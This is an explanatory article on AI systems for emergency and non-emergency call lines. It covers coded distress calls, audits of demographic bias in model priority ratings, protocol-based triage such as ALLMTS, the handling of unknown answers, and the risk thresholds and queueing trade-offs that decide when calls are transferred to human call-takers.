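Understanding a coded request takes more than hearing the words correctly. In 2019, a woman in Oregon, Ohio, called 911 and pretended to order a pizza because her mother's boyfriend was attacking her mother. The dispatcher had never had such a call, CNN (2019) reported, but he noticed that she wasn't drunk and that she insisted she had the right number. He asked questions she could answer safely. When he asked whether they needed medical help, she replied "No. With pepperoni", according to the Fort Worth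 Star-Telegram. He sent officers without lights and sirens to avoid warning the man.

Besides recognising the disguised request, an AI would have to play along without saying anything that a person near the phone shouldn't hear, and tell the officers to arrive quietly. Announcing at the start that an AI is answering for 911 could put the caller in danger. The vendor Knogin advertises an AI that can switch to keypad answers or carry on a cover conversation, and that treats doubtful signals as distress. Treating them as distress is a sensible default, but the company's description includes no test results. Until someone publishes test results, an AI that suspects a coded call should transfer it immediately.

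### Judging the same words differently

An AI can transcribe every word correctly and still treat people unequally. Guey, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (May 2026), using typed transcripts to rule out mishearing. They wrote 15 pairs of calls that were identical except for one detail. In five pairs, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In another five, one version described the suspect as a Black man. In the last five, a man in one version was a woman in the other. Eleven language models rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, giving 19,800 ratings on a five-level scale from OMEGA, for calls that need no officer, to ECHO, the most urgent.

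The table shows the average change in priority, in levels, regardless of direction. An average of 0.2 is equivalent to one call in five moving by one level.

| Detail changed | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |

Almost all of this came from ambiguous calls. The average change was 0.207 for the nine ambiguous scenarios, such as loitering or an abandoned bag, but only 0.015 for the six that described violence in progress. Human dispatchers also find unclear calls harder. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers classified 93% of in-progress incidents correctly and 83% of the others.

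The models' priorities matched stereotypes in only some cases. A Muslim cue raised the average priority of a call about an abandoned bag in a subway station by 0.39 levels in English, but lowered that of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.23. With the same cue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority of the loitering call by 1.7 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. When a caller reported being followed home, the priority was higher if the victim was a woman. It fell by 0.22 levels in English if the caller said that the follower was Black. This would mean slower help for the person being followed, though it may look like leniency towards the suspect.

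The average change also depended on the model, at 0.269 levels for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick. Developers have since released newer models, so a centre would need to repeat the test on the one it plans to use.

The audit's statistics probably overstate its certainty. Each set of 30 ratings used only ten different combinations of opening and closing phrases, three times each, with the models set to answer as consistently as possible, so many of the 30 were near-copies rather than independent evidence. Five scenarios per category are also too few to establish that religion matters more than race in general. Models can also treat suspects equally and still rate a call wrongly. Guey and colleagues designed a workplace hostage call to merit an ECHO rating, yet report that every model rated it one level lower, whatever the suspect's appearance.

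A centre can test for mishearing by having people with different voices read the same script and comparing the transcripts. It can test for unequal judgement by keeping the transcript fixed and changing one detail, as the audit did. With a direct-audio model, the caller's voice could affect the priority even if the model recognised every word, so the centre would also have to compare the priorities the model assigns to different voices. EMS1 reports that a 2019 memo in Seattle warned of AI bias based on accents, disabilities and race, which either mishearing or unequal judgement could cause.

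The remedies also differ. Zhou and colleagues trained models on fewer than 1,000 synthetic examples and improved their accuracy on street names by nearly 60% for people whose main language was not English. That training would not stop a language model from rating a call differently when it contains a Muslim name. Clearer criteria for ambiguous calls are more likely to help with that problem.

### Confirming answers and handling unclear audio

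An AI should repeat back the location and every answer that could change the priority. It should include the town or a cross street with the location, because a caller on a bad line may agree to a name that sounds like the right one. Dispatchers don't need to wait for this confirmation before sending a crew. If someone else may be listening, the AI should not repeat details of the danger.

If the AI checks what the caller said by asking "He's not breathing?", both "yes" and "no" can mean that he isn't. The answer to "Is he breathing, or has he stopped?" is harder to misread.

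The AI should transfer a call when the audio is unclear. Galbraith and colleagues propose a version of this rule in a design they have not yet tested on emergency calls. The speech recogniser gives each utterance a confidence score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.4 flags the call for immediate human review. The software marks doubtful details as uncertain when the score is between 0.4 and 0.7.

This score can hide doubt about a single word because it averages over the whole utterance. If a recogniser gives nine words a probability of 0.99 and the word "not" a probability of 0.3, the score is still 0.88. If it drops "not" altogether, no doubtful word remains to lower the score. The AI should therefore check its confidence in the critical words separately, and repeat the answer back even when the score is high.

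An AI should never record unclear audio as a no. If it asks whether anyone is hurt and picks up only traffic noise, it should record the answer as unknown and transfer the call to a person, with that question marked as unanswered.

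## Asking the triage questions and assigning a priority

Once the AI has the caller's words, it must decide what to ask next and how urgent the call is. Developers can leave both decisions to a language model, which judges urgency from what it learned in training, or they can give the model a protocol. With a protocol, the model only answers the protocol's questions from what the caller has said, and ordinary software applies a fixed rule to turn those answers into a priority.

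When an AI follows a protocol, a supervisor can trace any priority to one question and its answer. A model that judges urgency itself can also give reasons, but those reasons need not be based on the centre's adopted standard.

### How ALLMTS works

The most direct comparison of the two designs comes from nurses' telephone advice lines. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows the commercial guidelines nurses use to decide whether a caller needs an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment or care at home. The system works from a nurse's written note of the call. In one note from the October study, a 59-year-old woman had dropped a pan half an hour earlier because her left arm suddenly went weak. Her strength returned within five minutes.

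A language model first extracts the patient's age, sex and main complaint (normally the most urgent one) from the note. A search program compares the note and the complaint with the titles of 314 adult guidelines and keeps the 50 closest. The model then picks one of those 50, or none if nothing fits.

Each guideline groups its questions by the response they lead to, from calling an ambulance down to care at home. The model answers each question true or false. One question is whether the patient is vomiting and the vomit contains red blood or black material like coffee grounds, with an exception for a few red streaks on a single occasion. The model judges each part of the question, and ordinary software combines the results.

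The software then goes down the list from the most urgent group and stops at the first yes, which determines the response. The woman with the weak arm should go to an emergency department now, even though she feels normal again. Some questions point to a more suitable guideline, and the software then starts again with that one.

### How much the protocol helps

The guidelines' publisher supplied 566 written scenarios, each labelled with the correct response from a list of 14. A language model drafted the scenarios, and nurses edited and checked them. Janiszewski and colleagues compared ALLMTS with three simpler versions, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The percentages are rounded.

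| Version | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Model that reads the chosen guideline and decides | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Model alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline. Having it answer the questions one by one and then applying a fixed rule added only five percentage points.

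The model alone did badly partly because it had no access to the guidelines' fine distinctions, such as whether a patient should see someone within four hours or within a day. When it only had to choose among five broad levels of urgency, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 94% for the version given the guideline and 96% for ALLMTS. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which might do better unaided, but even a very capable model can't be expected to apply a service's rules if it has never been given the guidelines.

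In nine scenarios ALLMTS found no true answer and gave no response. The study counted these as under-triage, and they make up roughly 40% of ALLMTS's under-triage errors. They would be less dangerous on a live line than confident mistakes, because software can easily detect a missing response and transfer the caller.

Other tests also favour fixed rules, though by very different margins. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which small language models read patients' records, and then either fixed rules or the model itself applied treatment guidelines. On one benchmark, with one of the models, the rules reached the right conclusion in 96% of cases, against 84% for the best alternative. On another, they led by less than half a percentage point. Rules can't correct facts that the model has misread. When software staged lung cancers from details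 the model had extracted, it was right in less than a third of cases.

The software in *LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews finished 911 calls to check whether the call-taker asked and did what the protocol required. It doesn't set priorities. On 1,244 real calls from Nashville, GPT-4o scored 11 out of 100 for completing the whole review form correctly when it received the form in one piece, and 59 when it also had the manuals and worked examples. It scored 94 when fixed logic split the form into small questions and combined the answers.

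### Why 95% may not carry over to live calls

Each ALLMTS scenario was written to test one question in one guideline, so it includes the details that question needs. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. They also tested ALLMTS on two older sets of case descriptions by other researchers, and accuracy fell to 41% on the first set (43 cases) and 58% on the second (37 cases). More than half of the errors on the first set came from ALLMTS giving no response, while most errors on the second were wrong answers with no sign of a problem.

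Clinical experts judged that these descriptions lacked the detail needed to apply the guidelines without asking the patient a further question. An emergency caller's opening words often give even less detail, so the two lower figures may be a better indication than the 95% figure of how ALLMTS would handle the first few sentences of a call.

ALLMTS also never spoke to anyone, and the test began with the patient's answers already written down. The note about the weak arm records that the woman had no headache, no trouble speaking and no change in her vision. With a real patient, a nurse would have had to think of those questions, ask them clearly and judge whether the answers were reliable.

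### When nobody has mentioned breathing

ALLMTS treats anything the note does not mention as false (a closed-world assumption). This is reasonable if a nurse has already asked everything that matters, but dangerous on a live call, where the caller may not have mentioned a symptom because nobody asked about it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) calls the ability to recognise this "reasoning from silence" and argues that language models lack it. In its example, a woman tells a triage tool about a headache that began the day before, and the model doesn't ask about danger signs she hasn't mentioned.

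Suppose a man rings and says, "My neighbour's slumped in his garden chair and I can't wake him," but doesn't mention breathing. The table applies an invented, much simplified protocol to his words.

| Question, most urgent first | Response if true | If silence means false | If silence means unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he unconscious and not breathing normally? | Cardiac arrest response, chest compressions | False | Unknown |
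| Is he unconscious? | Ambulance with lights and sirens | True | True |
| Is he awake but unwell? | Ambulance in normal traffic | False | False |

If the software treats silence as "false", it stops at the question about consciousness. An ambulance sets off quickly, but nobody tells the caller to start chest compressions. If the neighbour's heart has stopped, he may be dead by the time the crew arrives, and the record will show "false" for a question nobody asked.

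The result also depends on how the protocol words the question. If the question were "Is he breathing normally?", the software would again count silence as false and treat every unconscious patient as a cardiac arrest until the caller mentioned breathing. That error is safer, but the software would still have no evidence about the patient's breathing.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) defines this distinction precisely. Under an open-world rule, a statement is unknown if nobody has stated or denied it and it does not follow from the known facts. It becomes false by default only if someone has declared the relevant list of facts complete. On an emergency call, no such list is complete until the AI has asked about those facts. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), which turns British clinical guidance into software,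 gives a similar warning about patient records, recommending that clinicians check whether a finding is absent, unknown or explicitly denied.

Allowing "unknown" as a third answer lets the software work out which missing answers matter. "Unconscious and not breathing normally" is unknown for the neighbour because it could still be true, depending on his breathing. If the caller had said that the man was awake, the statement would be false however he was breathing, and the software could rule out this response without that answer.

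*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical-advice system that uses this kind of logic. The system tries to resolve an unknown only if it could change which guidance applies, though it does this by having a model re-examine the written case instead of asking the patient. A danger sign also still counts when the system doesn't know whether an exception applies. Likewise, if a caller reports vomiting blood, the AI should keep the response urgent until it has established that there were only a few streaks of blood and that it happened only once.

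The neighbour is unconscious, so the AI should ask at once whether he is breathing while a dispatcher sends the ambulance. The answer could make the response more urgent. If the caller can't tell, the AI should transfer the call immediately instead of repeating the question, because the Western Australian calls showed that doubt about breathing is itself a warning sign.

Other projects have made similar choices. *Script Gap* (2025) tested models on health messages in Indian languages. Its labellers could choose "Insufficient Information" but had to choose "Emergency" when torn between the two. Rath, Prock-Schauer and colleagues (2026) report in *KI Leitstelle* that a control centre in Vienna wanted its AI for booking patient transport to connect callers to a person immediately if it could not understand them.

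### Getting the model to ask

An "unknown" option in the software does not help if the model guesses instead of using it. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on patients' written descriptions of their symptoms, revealed in stages. Only 33.5% of responses asked for more information when that was the right step. The models had been told to be brief, safe and action-oriented, and the request for brevity may have discouraged questions, so a prompt designed for emergency calls might do better.

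Models also differ in how well they ask questions. *PSEBench* (2026) removed facts from reports of patient-safety incidents and let models ask for them. Most of the leading commercial models asked roughly one question per case, while the three models specialised in medicine almost never asked any. A small general-purpose model asked four or more questions in most cases but recovered few of the missing facts. A centre therefore has to check whether the AI asks for the right facts, as well as how often it asks.

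Clear instructions may help. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), for example, a model reading hospital notes must answer "yes", "no" or "not documented", and may answer "no" only if the note contains explicit evidence. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version of ALLMTS that can answer "unknown" and then either ask the caller a question or pass the decision to a nurse, but they have not yet evaluated it.

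Allowing "unknown" as an answer might also reduce unequal treatment. In the audit of police calls by Guey and colleagues, the bias appeared mainly in ambiguous calls, and the models could reply only with a priority level. A model that could ask what the man near the monument was doing would need to guess less from his clothes. Nobody has tested this, and a biased model could also ask more suspicious questions about some people than about others.

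### Why repeated agreement does not show correctness

A centre might try to catch mistakes by running the AI several times on the same call and comparing the answers. Janiszewski and colleagues ran each version ten times on 50 of their scenarios, using the five broad levels of urgency.

| Version | Right every time | Sometimes right | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 47 | 3 | 0 |
| Model that reads the guideline | 43 | 6 | 1 |
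| Model with web search | 28 | 13 | 9 |
| Model alone | 28 | 10 | 12 |

The model alone gave the same wrong answer ten times in a row for 12 of the 50 scenarios. Those 12 produced about 70% of all its errors. Comparing its runs would flag the ten scenarios where its answers varied, but its answers to these 12 would look perfectly reliable.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so using several of them does not solve the problem either. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on conversations between triage nurses and patients. The models agreed with one another more than with the correct level of urgency, and their ratings clustered around the middle of the scale. A unanimous vote among three such models may therefore only reflect a shared error.

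Disagreement between runs is still a useful sign of uncertainty, and a centre could use it as a reason to transfer a call. But a centre can find errors that the AI repeats across runs only by comparing its answers with a reference standard, such as what the crew found.

### Evidence from real conversations

Written scenarios leave out most of what people say on the phone. Surgeons and trainees at the University at Buffalo used a language model to recommend how large a trauma team a hospital should prepare, based on transcripts of ambulance crews' calls to the hospital (Goldbaum, 2026). According to HospiMedica's *AI Analysis of EMS Calls Aids Pediatric Trauma Decision-Making*, the study covered 133 injured children, and more than 98% of the words in the transcripts were not medical. The model shortened the transcripts by about 80% and was about as accurate as trauma staff. It had an easier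 task than an AI that talks to the public, because paramedics had examined the children and knew what to report.

*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* used unedited conversations from an emergency department. Several models were reliable with only a basic prompt, and others improved when the prompt included examples. But the study left out the two most urgent of five triage levels, so it can't show whether the models would have recognised the sickest patients.

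The study closest to dispatch is *Potential of LLMs in Supporting Call-taking Processes of Emergency Dispatch Centers* (Franke, Reuter-Oppermann and Mentler, 2026). In it, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated emergency call transcripts using a standard medical checklist that starts with the airway and breathing. Both models did well without detailed guidelines and better with well-designed ones. This fits the ALLMTS result that the guideline provides most of the benefit.

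Few peer-reviewed studies have tested language models on emergency calls. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 journal studies of AI in this field from January 2021 to August 2026. Only two relied mainly on a language model, and both used simulated calls or invented scenarios. Eleven of the 18 developed new models of various kinds, but none tested its model on data from elsewhere.

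One of those 11 shows why a centre should check under-triage as well as accuracy. The model assigned the right level of urgency in 60.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists, and reduced over-triage from 45.7% to 31.1%. But it gave more patients too low a priority, raising under-triage from 6.7% to 8.1%.

### When following the protocol strictly fails

A protocol works best when the caller has one stable problem and describes it accurately. But a man might call about a deep cut on his hand and mention that he fainted before falling on the glass. A guideline for cuts may lead to stitches within a few hours, while one for fainting may send him to an emergency department immediately. ALLMTS is designed to choose the more urgent complaint and can switch guidelines, but it follows only one at a time.

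The AI could instead apply every guideline that plausibly fits and use the most urgent result. This would catch more emergencies, but each extra guideline adds another chance of a false alarm. A single priority may also not be enough. Chen and colleagues point out that a car crash can begin as a police matter and then also need medical and fire crews. Their software checks for each service separately, which would also suit a live system.

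The patient's condition may change during the call. A girl with a wasp sting may have only a sore arm when her mother rings but be struggling to breathe three minutes later. An AI that sets the priority only once will miss the change.

A model that judges urgency itself may also fail to adjust its rating to evidence that comes up later in the conversation. Srirag and colleagues measured agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 50 conversations in which models and clinicians could choose when to decide, three clinicians each scored at least 0.887, while the best model scored 0.295. Removing parts of the middle of the conversation made almost no difference to the models' scores, but removing the opening complaint did. When asked, two of the models could pick out the danger signs that came up later, but the models made poor use of such evidence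 when rating urgency.

Those 50 conversations were simulated, and the patients revealed more facts without getting worse, so the study is only indirect evidence about a case like the girl's. Still, it suggests that a model might keep treating her call as a wasp sting after her mother mentions the breathing.

A fixed rule can handle this if the software reapplies it after each new statement, so that one new danger sign raises the priority however the call began. Answers should also expire, because "She's breathing fine" is weak evidence about her breathing four minutes later. The software could reset that answer to unknown after a short time and have the AI ask again.

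The AI may also hear sounds that contradict what the caller says. A man may report that his wife is breathing while slow gasps are audible beside the phone, or a woman may say that everything is fine while someone screams behind her. A system that uses only a transcript of the caller's words would accept either answer. Lee and colleagues report that when an AI in Denmark missed cardiac arrests, callers had often described the symptoms misleadingly or said the patient was breathing normally.

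Fan and colleagues' system has a fourth answer, "both", for conflicting evidence. On a live call, the software could record the wife's breathing as "both" and have the AI ask the man to hold the phone near her mouth while it transfers him to a call-taker. The woman may not be able to speak freely, so the AI should transfer her call without mentioning the screaming.

Some dangers match no question in the protocol. If a caller with a headache mentions that their dog has been staggering, a language model might recognise possible carbon monoxide poisoning, even though a headache guideline may not mention pets. The model's judgement is useful here, but a model that rates 44% of scenarios too urgently shouldn't raise priorities by itself. It could instead ask an extra question, such as whether anyone else in the house feels ill, and transfer the caller if the answer is yes or unclear. It should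 never use its own judgement to lower a priority that the protocol has set.

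## How much risk should trigger a transfer

An AI often can't be sure whether a call is an emergency, so a centre has to decide how likely an emergency must be before the AI transfers the caller to a person. The answer depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to transfer someone needlessly.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that a call is an emergency, C_t the cost of a needless transfer and C_m the cost of a missed emergency. If the AI transfers the call, it is wrong only when there is no emergency, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_t. If it keeps the call, it is wrong only when there is one, so the expected cost is p × C_m. Transferring is the better choice when p × C_m is larger than (1 − p) × C_t, which rearranges to:

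p > C_t / (C_t + C_m)

If a missed emergency is 199 times as bad as a needless transfer, the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%. The AI should transfer a caller even when it is 99% sure the matter can wait.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's original model, in which the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. In that model, the harm of withholding treatment is the difference that treatment would have made to a sick patient. Likewise, C_m is the harm that a transfer would have prevented, which may be less than the whole harm of the emergency. For example, if a woman gives up on the AI and dials 911 a minute later, C_m is the harm caused by that minute's delay.

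A threshold also reflects how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to transfer a caller needlessly. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold, which implies that leaving a disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. An AI that transfers callers only when the chance of an emergency is above 50% treats a missed emergency as no worse than a needless transfer.

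### What a low threshold costs when emergencies are rare

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports how an AI performed on 169,049 emergency calls in Copenhagen, of which 1,110 concerned cardiac arrests. Its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4%. It therefore recognised about 944 arrests but raised a false alarm on 2.6% of the other calls, or about 4,370 times. Because arrests were so rare, only about 18% of its alerts were correct.

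Call-takers had a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 99.6%, and 55.8% of the cardiac arrests they suspected were real. At these rates, the AI recognised about 83 more arrests than the call-takers did and raised about 3,700 more false alarms, or 44 for each extra arrest. Its extra caution was worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 44 times as bad as a false alarm.

A positive predictive value of 18% is far above a threshold of 0.5%. About 0.1% of the calls that did not trigger an alert were arrests, which is below the threshold. But these figures are averages, and the weakest alerts, for which the threshold matters most, may have had a much lower chance of being right than 18%.

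A hypothetical non-emergency line receives 1,000 calls a day, 3% of them emergencies. That is slightly busier than the line Jeffcom 911 runs in Colorado. An AI with 99% sensitivity would miss 0.3 of the 30 daily emergencies, or about 110 a year. If its specificity were 80%, it would also make 194 needless transfers a day.

The centre could choose a less cautious setting, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. To compare the two settings, it can calculate the net benefit of each, as *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* does for a test that screens for opioid misuse. The centre would divide the number of needless transfers each day by the cost ratio, then subtract the result from the number of emergencies transferred each day.

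| Setting | Missed emergencies a year | Needless transfers a day | Net benefit if a miss is 199 times as bad | Net benefit if a miss is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (99% and 80%) | 110 | 194 | 28.7 | 27.7 |
| Less cautious (95% and 95%) | 548 | 49 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| Transfer everyone | 0 | 970 | 25.1 | 20.2 |
| Transfer no one | 10,950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious setting is better if a missed emergency is more than about 121 times as bad as a needless transfer. Below that ratio, the less cautious setting is better, even though the AI and the callers are the same.

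Models also differ in how cautious they are by default. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots that missed fewer psychiatric emergencies tended to rate other cases too urgently. A centre that uses a model's default settings therefore accepts its trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms, perhaps without knowing what that trade-off is.

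The share of emergencies differs between lines too. In February 2026, a nurse line run by CONFIRE, a Californian dispatch agency, completed 512 calls passed to it by emergency dispatch, and the nurses sent 126 of them back for emergency transport. If all 126 were true emergencies, they made up 25% of the calls, and the cautious AI from the table would have a positive predictive value of 62% on that line, compared with 13% on the invented one.

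### How needless transfers delay true emergencies

A needless transfer takes up a call-taker's time and can make other callers wait. How long they wait depends on how busy the centre is.

Suppose four call-takers answer both 911 calls and transfers from the AI. Calls last 134 seconds on average, the average talk time for 911 calls in July 2026 in the San Diego Police Department's *Dispatch Division 911 Report* (2026). In a busy hour, the cautious AI might make 12 of its 194 daily needless transfers. The table uses a standard formula for telephone queues, which assumes that calls arrive at random, that call-takers answer them in order and that nobody hangs up. The last column shows the extra waiting per needless transfer, added up across all the callers who needed a person.

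| Calls an hour that need a person | Average wait | Average wait with 12 needless transfers | Extra waiting per needless transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 50 | 9 seconds | 20 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 80 | 66 seconds | 163 seconds | 11 minutes |

A needless transfer delays almost nobody in the quiet hour, when a call-taker is nearly always free, but it holds up a long line of people in the busiest hour. Even in the middle case, the share of calls answered within 15 seconds falls from 89% to 79%, compared with the common American standard of 90%.

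C_t therefore rises with load, and the threshold should rise with it. Suppose a ratio of 1 to 199 is right for the hour with 50 calls, and delay is the only harm from a needless transfer. The threshold would then be 0.5% in that hour, about 0.02% in the quiet hour and about 6% in the busiest one.

These figures are rough. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) points out that impatient callers hang up and may soon redial, which the formula does not account for. The waits are also long-run averages, which a queue might not reach in a single bad hour. But talk time leaves out any work call-takers do after hanging up, so the true waits could be longer.

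With a 6% threshold, the AI would keep callers who have a 1-in-20 chance of an emergency, which many people would find unacceptable. The centre can avoid some of the delay by changing the order of the queue instead of the threshold. If it could put all 12 needless transfers behind everyone else in the busiest hour, the other callers would wait 92 seconds on average instead of 163. They would still wait longer than 66 seconds, because a call-taker who has started a needless call can't take the next one. The 12 callers at the back would wait more than ten minutes.

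No centre could sort its callers that well, since an AI that could identify needless transfers wouldn't make them. But a centre can rank callers by risk, putting someone with a 40% chance of an emergency ahead of someone with a 1% chance. *Stationary regimes of piecewise linear dynamical systems with priorities* (2024) describes a version of this that Paris uses for its police and fire calls. Very urgent callers go ahead of urgent ones in the queue for a second responder, and the first responder stays on the line with them while they wait.

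### Whether a person would do better

The theory behind these decisions began with machines that could decline to answer. Chow published papers on character recognition in 1957 and on the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, both cited in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025). Under Chow's rule, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a smaller penalty, c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers "no" if it is below c, and otherwise declines. If c is 0.2, the machine answers only when one answer is more than 80% likely.

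On an emergency line, the lower cut-off in this rule is much closer to zero, because missing an emergency does far more harm than transferring a call unnecessarily. There is no upper cut-off, because a caller with an obvious emergency also needs a person. The AI therefore keeps only the calls below the lower cut-off.

The rule depends only on which side of a cut-off a call's risk falls. At a threshold of 0.5%, an AI that confuses a 30% risk with a 60% risk does no harm, but confusing 0.2% with 2% changes whether the call is transferred. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice. Accuracy at such low risks is hard to check. If an AI rated 1,000 calls at exactly 0.5% and was right about the risk, the centre would expect five emergencies among them, but chance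 alone could easily produce anything from one to ten. Consistent ratings from the AI can't replace checking them against outcomes.

The same work describes methods that limit how often a system may decline. A centre might like such a limit because it makes staffing predictable, but the limit could be dangerous in a storm. The cautious AI transfers about 22% of calls on an ordinary day. If emergencies rose from 3% to 15% of calls, it would need to transfer 32%. A 25% limit would then leave about 70 of every 1,000 callers with the AI when it would otherwise have transferred them.

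Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining to decide and ignores what happens next. Learning to defer also considers the person who takes over. Madras and colleagues worked on this in 2018, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave a method for training a system with one part that makes a prediction and another that chooses whether the machine or the expert should decide. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine, so the machine's own uncertainty isn't enough to decide when to defer.

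If neither the AI nor the call-taker on duty can understand a caller who speaks only Urdu, a transfer helps only if it also brings in an interpreter. A transfer alone can help with a muffled call in English, because the call-taker may recognise a gasp that the transcript leaves out. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this by letting the expert have information that the machine lacks.

The threshold also depends on the call-taker's skill. If call-takers recognise only half of a certain kind of emergency, a transfer prevents only about half of the harm. If missing that emergency would otherwise count as 199 times as bad as a needless transfer, it now counts as about 100 times as bad, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to about 1%. Under the formula, the AI would therefore transfer fewer callers with the emergencies that staff find hardest to recognise. The centre would do better to train its call-takers,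 or send those callers to a nurse, than to raise the threshold.

Mozannar and Sontag also show why it can help to train a model together with the part that decides when to defer. In one of their examples, a simple model does badly on two groups of cases when it tries to handle both, but it can do well on one if it leaves the other to an expert who handles that group well. On an emergency line, the AI could similarly concentrate on noise complaints and towed cars, as long as the part that decides when to defer still recognises emergencies reliably.

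### Deferring to people who are already busy

Early work on learning to defer treated the expert as always available. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each expert receives in a set period, such as a working day, because a workload that is manageable on average over a month can still be far too heavy on some days. For emergency calls, even a one-day limit covers too long a period, since a queue can become dangerous within minutes.

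In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) model an AI that checks social media posts and sends some to a queue for human review. They argue that fixed thresholds waste human effort because the numbers of posts and reviewers both vary. Their rule sends a post to a reviewer only when the expected harm of relying on the AI outweighs the delay that one more post would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

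*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) reaches a similar rule and proves that the best threshold never falls as the queue grows. It also considers an AI that becomes less reliable, as might happen when a storm brings unfamiliar kinds of calls. The threshold should then fall if the added risk of relying on the AI outweighs the harm from the extra crowding. Because a storm can also lengthen the queue, it could push the threshold in both directions, and a centre would need to know how badly its AI was performing to tell which effect was stronger.

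Their most useful result for a centre is that no threshold can keep callers safe and the queue under control if the calls that people must handle for safety exceed what the staff can handle on average. In the earlier example, four call-takers can handle at most about 107 calls an hour. If 95 people an hour call 911 and safety requires another 15 transfers an hour, the queue will keep growing until people hang up. The centre needs more call-takers, or help from a neighbouring centre.

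Centres rarely know in advance how reliable their AI is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns its own reliability while it operates, but gets feedback on an answer only when it defers the case to an expert. If the system becomes too confident about some kind of case, it stops deferring those cases and never gets the feedback that would correct the error. The paper's solution is to assume the lowest reliability that fits the evidence so far. The system defers often at first, then less as the evidence builds up, while taking the length of the queue into account.

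On a non-emergency line, call-takers find out what was wrong with the callers they speak to but not with those the AI handles alone. A centre should therefore start with a low threshold for transfer and raise it for a type of call only once it has good evidence that the AI handles that type safely. It can get some of that evidence by ringing back a random sample of callers whom the AI did not transfer.

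None of these studies tested emergency calls. Wang and Rachev simulated content moderation, and Saketos and colleagues used mathematics and medical exam questions, with experts who were always right. Their queues also differ from a telephone line because a reviewer can return to a post an hour later, while a caller who has hung up may be impossible to reach.

### Calls to transfer without estimating the risk

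Some facts should trigger a transfer no matter how low the AI estimates the risk to be. New Orleans relies entirely on this kind of rule. Other centres combine rules with the AI's judgement. In Wisconsin, Waukesha County describes "embedded rules" that screen calls alongside the AI. Dane County (2026) says its assistant can transfer callers when it detects an urgent situation or when they ask for a person.

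A centre should have at least these six triggers:

- The caller asks for a person. The caller may know something that the AI hasn't asked about, or may be unable to say it aloud.
- The caller needs help to come, but the AI can't establish where. If the line drops, nobody can send a crew. A call-taker may be able to work out the place from landmarks.
- Someone may be unconscious or not breathing normally. Doubt is itself a warning sign here, and a patient in cardiac arrest needs compressions within minutes.
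- Someone at the scene has a weapon, or may have one. The danger can change in seconds, and a badly chosen question could make it worse if the wrong person overhears.
- A child is calling without an adult. The child may not know the address or realise how ill a parent is.
- The AI has failed to understand the caller twice. Its estimate of the risk then depends on words it may have misheard.

The last trigger matters most for callers who have strong accents or are in distress, because existing emergency systems don't adapt to Caribbean accents or to changes in speech under stress (Galbraith et al.).

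In each of the six situations, the AI's estimate is likely to be unreliable or a mistake would be especially harmful. Fixed triggers are also easier to audit than a probability. If a caller asked for a person, a supervisor can check the recording to see whether the AI transferred the call.

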